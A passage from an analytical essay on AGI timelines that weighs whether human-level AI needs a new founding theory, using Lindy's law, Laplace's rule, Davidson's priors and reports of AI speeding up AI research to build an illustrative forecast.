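| On-the-spot reasoning | Much better on text than on images of the same puzzles | Business as usual |
| Hearing | A small company's voice models ahead of the largest companies' | Business as usual |
| Speed | Slower than people at some tasks with images, sound or computer use | Business as usual |
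| Working memory | 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5 on a spatial test, still below people | Business as usual |
| Accurate recall | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of hard factual questions, Claude models far fewer | Business as usual |
| Lasting memory of new experience | Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

The researchers think nothing in the list needs a paradigm shift. Their evidence is good where they can point to a trend or to a competitor that already does better. They were also right about reasoning. They thought poor perception was holding models back on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have since been solved mostly through ordinary engineering.

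Intuitive physics is the weakest entry. The best models had made almost no progress on the test, and Khoja and Hiscott were optimistic because general improvements tend to raise scores everywhere. LeCun thinks this gap needs a different kind of system, and near-chance results don't rule that out. The entry for lasting memory is also a guess, though a reasonable one. Khoja and Hiscott rely mainly on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that several ideas close to existing ones might work. Sutton, who agrees with Amodei about little else on this subject, also thinks a method will solve it.

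The scoring could make AGI look closer than it is. The score has ten equal parts, so a system that formed no long-term memories could still get 90%. Khoja and Hiscott set the threshold at 95%, so a system that was perfect at everything else would need only half marks for long-term memory. They also say that a system may be only as strong as its weakest ability, a standard that would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

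A deeper problem is that the list probably omits abilities nearly everyone has, because psychologists arrived at its ten abilities by studying how people's test scores differ. Almost everyone can learn a job over several months, choose what to work on, and guess why a stranger is cutting a groove in a piece of wood. Deutsch would say that the last of these is the whole problem of building AGI. A list without it can't show that only engineering and one breakthrough remain. The classification also has no place for a founding theory, since its largest category is for breakthroughs the size of the transformer. In a note added later to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja nonetheless says newer models have made him more confident in his forecast of an even chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

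### Why they disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what AGI means, since a lower standard leaves less to discover. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. But in the interview that R&D World describes, he meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. Marcus might well accept both judgments, but he objects to the label. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he complains that Huang offered no definition, and says that Astra meets only one or two points of his own ten-point definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that beat people at "most economically valuable work", which is a lower standard than the full range of human cognition that Hassabis requires. Altman called AGI "a very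 poorly defined term" a few days before Brockman welcomed its arrival, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

They also differ in how much they trust benchmarks. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported near-perfect scores on hard mathematics, ARC-AGI-3 and a hacking test, all of which have answers that a program can check. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of work tasks from 44 occupations, which is closer to the definition of AGI in its charter. Even a high score on GDPval would only show that a system can do single tasks, not hold a job for months. Roitblat goes further and calls it a fallacy to infer how a machine solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. A system with general intelligence would pass the test, but so might a system using a method that works only on that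 test.

This is true of any one test, but people constantly reason from a result back to its best explanation, which is called abduction. Each new and unfamiliar test a model passes makes it less likely that the model's success comes from a collection of special tricks. All the tests may still share some feature, such as clear rules, that most real work lacks.

People also disagree because they have different ideas of what intelligence is. Brockman is betting on one model that handles text, speech and images with small adjustments. Deutsch expects one idea to explain how people create knowledge. Although they are at opposite ends of the table, both think intelligence is basically one thing. Marcus thinks it is many things, so he has less reason than either to expect a founding theory, because a mind made of separate parts would need several separate advances. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind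 scientist, doubts that people are good general learners at all. He suggests that evolution gave us a head start on what matters in human life, such as faces and social decisions. If so, people learn quickly partly because they have useful biases, which engineers could copy one at a time or do without.

People on every side have financial reasons to believe what they do. Nvidia sells the chips that scaling requires, and OpenAI gains publicity from announcing a new era. However, Brockman's announcement in September 2026 could not have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended them under the old contract, but the companies removed that clause in April.

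The critics have interests too. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Odyssey, Unreasonable Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs have together raised more than $3.3 billion by arguing that LLMs are not enough. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. IBM, where Rossi works, is developing the kind of hybrid she recommends. University researchers, who made up two-thirds of the AAAI sample, mostly can't afford to train the largest models, and might prefer to think that ideas matter more than computing power. Frosst is a partial exception, because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI even though his company sells them.

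These incentives not only cancel out but also favor short-term projects, because a company that wants investors has to promise something it can build within several years, whether that is a larger LLM or a replacement for one. Few investors would put a billion dollars into a theory that might take a century to find, so people who think such a theory is necessary are less likely to run laboratories, and journalists are less likely to ask for their forecasts. The scarcity of people at Deutsch's end of the table is therefore weaker evidence against the fourth premise than it looks. The stronger evidence is that when critics of LLMs name what is missing, they nearly always name something an engineer could start building now.

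## What a needed breakthrough would imply about dates

Even if human-level AI requires a founding theory, it is far off only if that theory is far off. According to the fifth premise, great discoveries are rare, so the wait will be long. In McCarthy's more careful version, their rarity means that nobody can say how long the wait will be.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

Karl Popper made the best philosophical case for the careful form. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was arguing against the belief that history follows laws that let people predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses. New knowledge changes history, so predicting history would require knowing future discoveries.

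In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 forecasting the world's future energy supply. The forecaster could not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could be a source of energy. Predicting that discovery would have required making it. Even a forecaster who somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might not have foreseen that an environmental movement would turn people against reactors, and so might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere.

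This shows that nobody can predict what a discovery will consist of, but it doesn't rule out estimating when one will come. Mathematicians in 1950 could reasonably expect someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis one day without knowing how the proof would go. Similarly, an AI researcher who doesn't have a method of continual learning can still describe what it would have to do and guess how long it will take to find.

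Popper also objected to estimating rates. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions, but a rate of discovery is only a trend, and trends change when the conditions behind them change. He accepted that trends can be useful in practice. Deutsch is stricter. He accepts a probability when a good explanation supplies it, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

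Deutsch does accept some forecasts with dates. In the same interview he praises a book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He reckons it was only five years off and counts it as correct because its author explained why the system could not last. There are also partial explanations of the rate of discovery, such as Merton's account of how a problem becomes ripe once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, but they justify only rough estimates. Someone who refuses to make any estimate cannot consistently say that the breakthrough is far off, or that it is coming soon.

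### Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander made a rough estimate of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He was answering people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore too distant to worry about. Alexander doesn't dispute the first two claims, but asks how new the paradigm has to be. He pictures AI methods as a family tree and looks for the most recent ancestor that LLMs and AGI would share. If LeCun is right, AGI will use deep learning but not LLMs, so the missing advance is about as large as the transformer. A more radical critic might say that AGI needs a replacement for deep learning itself.

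To turn size into time, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the expected further wait for something grows with the time already passed. If $T$ years have passed since the last advance of a given size, then

$$P(\text{wait longer than } t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

This follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between the last advance and the next. The remaining wait is longer than $t$ only if the $T$ years since the last advance make up less than $T/(T+t)$ of the whole gap, which has probability $T/(T+t)$.

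If the last advance came $T$ years ago, the chance of another is 25% within $T/3$ years and 50% within $T$ years. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of another advance as large within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. He points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

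He considered only these two sizes, but the formula works for any other, including that of a founding theory. Turing's 1936 paper on computation is the most recent clear example of such a theory.

| Latest advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
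| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Information theory, 1948 | 78 | 26 years | 78 years | 11% |
| Turing's computability, 1936 | 90 | 30 years | 90 years | 10% |
| Natural selection, 1859 | 167 | 56 years | 167 years | 6% |
| Newton's mechanics, 1687 | 339 | 113 years | 339 years | 3% |

The need for a great discovery is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a long wait if the discovery has to be a founding theory, but a poor one if a new method would do. Estimating from Turing's paper instead of the transformer makes the median wait ten times as long. Whether Shannon's theory counts as a founding theory matters less. But if the discovery must equal Newton's, and nobody has equaled him since, the median wait is more than three centuries. Estimating from Turing's paper gives about an 80% chance that the wait will fall within McCarthy's range of five to 500 years.

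The starting date is doubtful for another reason. The time since Turing's paper is evidence about when any science will next get a founding theory, and that science could be cosmology rather than the study of intelligence. There is no earlier founding theory of intelligence to count from. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 gives a 25% chance of such a theory within 23 years, while counting from Aristotle, who also wrote about how people reason, gives a 25% chance within about eight centuries.

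The waits between landmarks on Alexander's own list vary widely. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, came in 1967, followed by deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, with gaps of 43, seven, five and two years. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, a forecaster using Alexander's formula would have calculated the same 25% chance of another landmark within three years that Alexander did nine years after the transformer. The next landmark took another 34 years. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it. The shrinking gaps may mean that progress has sped up, or only that recent advances look larger now than they will in 2060.

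Developers would also need time to turn a new method into AGI. Alexander expects this delay to be short, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up to a scale they have now reached. He adds that the companies have little reason to try new approaches while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies test proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume from where it stopped.

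This is the weakest part of his essay, because he assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. The next advance as large as the transformer also might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two separate advances of that size, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

### Laplace's rule

Another approach is to start from the long failure to build AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a rule for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the outset treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

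$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Applied to the 70 years since 1956, Laplace's formula gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, for a breakthrough in the next ten years. That is close to the figure Lindy's law gives for a founding theory, but the two results don't support each other, because Laplace's formula is Lindy's law with $T = n + 1$. If the trials last a day instead of a year, the two are almost identical.

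Tom Davidson started from this calculation in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, then explained its flaws. At the start of 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Treating each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Even the most optimistic people at Dartmouth would have found such odds absurd. Because the rule's initial estimates are far too high, its estimates after 70 failures are still too high.

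Davidson's solution was to choose the chance of success in the first year from history instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If that chance is $1/N$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

He looked at eleven ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to develop. The median time to completion was 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed. After considering other comparisons too, he favored an $N$ between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. The probability over the next ten years is 5.6% if $N$ is 100, 2.6% if it is 300, and 0.9% if it is 1,000.

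With $N = 300$, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. So the failure to build AGI since 1956 gives little support to anyone who thinks it is very unlikely in the next decade. Davidson points out that nearly all of that pessimism has to come from a prior belief that the project would take hundreds or thousands of years.

His results also depend on what counts as a trial. For the period to 2036, his central estimate was 4% if he counted calendar years, 8% if he counted researchers' working years, and 15% if he counted growth in computation. After combining several versions, he settled on about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He called these choices highly subjective. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a post explaining the method, called the method useless, arguing that nothing in AI research corresponds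 to a clear-cut "first trial" whose success has a sensible probability.

A more serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that his method uses the fact that AGI does not exist but ignores how close researchers seem to be. In 2020 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now that AI systems prove famous conjectures and finish day-long software jobs, the omission more likely makes the figures too low. His estimates also cover AGI by any route, so they don't measure the wait for a founding theory.

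### Seven years from obscurity

Bouchard and Byrnes argued about the next stage, from the first papers on a new approach to a working AGI. In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard reasoned partly that LLMs would never become AGI, and that any replacement, even one found soon, would be extremely unlikely to develop into AGI that quickly.

Byrnes also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, so he objected only to the second point. His counterexample was LLMs. In 2018 they were an obscure idea in a paper or two, and no AI system could pass a school science test meant for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, LLMs could pass doctoral qualifying exams in many subjects and solve mathematical olympiad problems. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded ridiculous. Byrnes suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would take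 seven years or less. He thought it might develop faster than LLMs did, since it would begin with far more computation, better software and many more trained engineers.

Bouchard replied that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years, so they could not show that seven years was enough. Other examples took much longer. About four decades passed between the first version of backpropagation in 1970 and the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and 73 years between the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 and AlphaGo's victory. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that it would take at least another decade. Bouchard also doubted that software tuned for today's networks would help a very different approach, and thought that people with unusual ideas would have trouble getting funding, although LeCun's and Silver's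 companies have since had no trouble getting it.

The length of the wait in these examples depends on where one starts and stops counting. For much of backpropagation's four decades, the fast computers and large datasets it needed were not yet available, whereas a new method would have them from the beginning. The starting date is also unclear because, as Byrnes pointed out, the right approach may have been in print for ten years or more without producing anything impressive enough for people to notice.

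His strongest point was to ask what justified such a low number. Bouchard had cited Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of new science, but if nobody can know how long a new approach will take, Bouchard can't know that seven years is extremely unlikely to be enough. Bouchard then described the judgment as an intuition from watching the field, and said the 0.1% figure was not meant for this step alone. Such an intuition is a reasonable basis for doubt, but not for near-certainty. During the same exchange, Bouchard mentioned that the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a test that AI systems have since nearly solved.

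Once someone discovered a founding theory, somebody would still have to turn it into a machine. That took less than seven years for the atomic bomb, 30 for radio, and 12 for Turing's paper. Engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory in 1948.

### More researchers and harder problems

Lindy's law measures the wait in years, but discoveries come from research effort, and much more of it now goes into AI than in the past. The formula can use effort instead of time. Suppose, for illustration, that annual research effort doubles every ten years. The median wait for another advance the size of the transformer then falls from nine years to five and a half. For a founding theory, it falls from 90 years to ten, because the next decade will see as much research as all the years since Turing's paper.

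That result is hard to believe. It depends on the assumption that a year of research today contributes as much to the next founding theory as a year did in 1936. But Ricón's list of discoveries on this scale ends with the theory of computation, even though most of the scientists who have ever lived have worked since then. Either the list omits something or founding theories don't arrive in proportion to the number of people looking for them.

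The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues studied the same problem in ordinary innovation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of components on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Alexander argues that later discoveries are usually harder but more people look for them, so the time between advances stays about the same. If that is right, measuring the wait in years is reasonable after all. He thinks advances in AI will come faster than this pattern implies because the field's workforce has grown unusually fast.

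Deutsch says physics has more easy discoveries within reach than ever, but that the scientific community stigmatizes attempts to make them. On his view, a change of attitude could speed up fundamental discovery, and nobody could forecast the speedup from the past rate.

### AI as a researcher

AI could change the rate more than hiring does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

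OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over rather than from better models.

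For the fifth premise, it matters more who has the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them about this. They credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea of their own worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the ideas they named. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that the agents remain weak at research judgment and planning experiments.

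The effect on the overall speed of progress is harder to measure. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI calculates that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch's own figure is modestly lower, at 14 points a year since late 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a larger change at Anthropic after examining internal data for about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thinks AI probably accounts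 for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so it is hard to judge whether the acceleration will continue. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

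Google DeepMind has given different accounts of whether its progress is speeding up. In October, it drew on internal measurements to report no significant speed-up, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the faster development of its models to advances in AI that helps build later AI, as Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports. Both accounts could be true if the change was very recent.

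The acceleration that the companies report is mostly in coding, running experiments and analyzing results. How much this shortens the wait for a discovery depends on how much of the work is of that kind. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding and experiments make up 80% of the work of finding a new method, and AI makes them five times as fast, the method arrives 2.8 times as fast. If they make up only 20% of the work of finding a founding theory, because most of it is hard thinking about what the question should be, the theory arrives only 1.2 times as fast. Both shares are guesses, but present AI probably shortens the wait for a new method much more than the wait for a founding theory, unless it starts to supply the central ideas too. One OpenAI researcher had no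 confidence that people would stay ahead of AI at this for long.

### A worked forecast

Nobody knows whether a founding theory is necessary, so a forecast has to allow for both possibilities. Let $q$ be the probability that human-level AI needs one. Let $a$ be the chance of human-level AI within ten years if it doesn't, and $b$ the chance if it does. The forecast is then

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Here $a$ is 60%, and $b$ comes from Lindy's law, with Turing's paper as the last founding theory. If turning the new theory into a machine takes five years, the theory must arrive within five years, and the chance of that is 5/95, or about 5%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a hundred years, assuming a 95% chance of success in that time if no founding theory is necessary.

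| Probability that a founding theory is necessary ($q$) | Human-level AI within ten years | No human-level AI within a hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 5% |
| 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 49% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% |
| 80% | 16% | 40% |
| 95% | 8% | 46% |

Raising the probability that a founding theory is needed from 0% to 20% only lowers the chance of human-level AI within ten years from 60% to 49%, but it nearly triples the chance that human-level AI will take more than a century. Someone who thinks such a theory may be needed, but is not convinced, should therefore widen their range of dates much more than they postpone the earliest ones.

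With these numbers, a forecaster who gives a ten-year probability below 10% has to be more than 91% sure that a founding theory is necessary. A probability below 0.1% would require being more than 99.8% sure, even if $b$ were zero. None of the arguments for a missing principle, including Deutsch's and Penrose's, is strong enough to justify that much certainty.

Disagreement about $a$ can matter just as much. A forecaster might be certain that AGI needs at least one more advance the size of the transformer, and allow five years to develop it. By Lindy's law, such an advance has a 5/14 chance of arriving within the next five years, so $a$ is about 36%. With $q$ at 20%, the ten-year forecast is about 30%. That forecaster could agree with the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would be enough, and still consider human-level AI within ten years a serious possibility.

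The value of $b$ is based on the assumption that founding theories will keep appearing at the rate of the past 90 years, when only people could look for them. If AI systems that fall short of human level in other ways could help find the needed theory, $b$ would be higher. For someone who puts $q$ at 50%, raising $b$ from 5% to 30% would increase the ten-year forecast from 33% to 45%.
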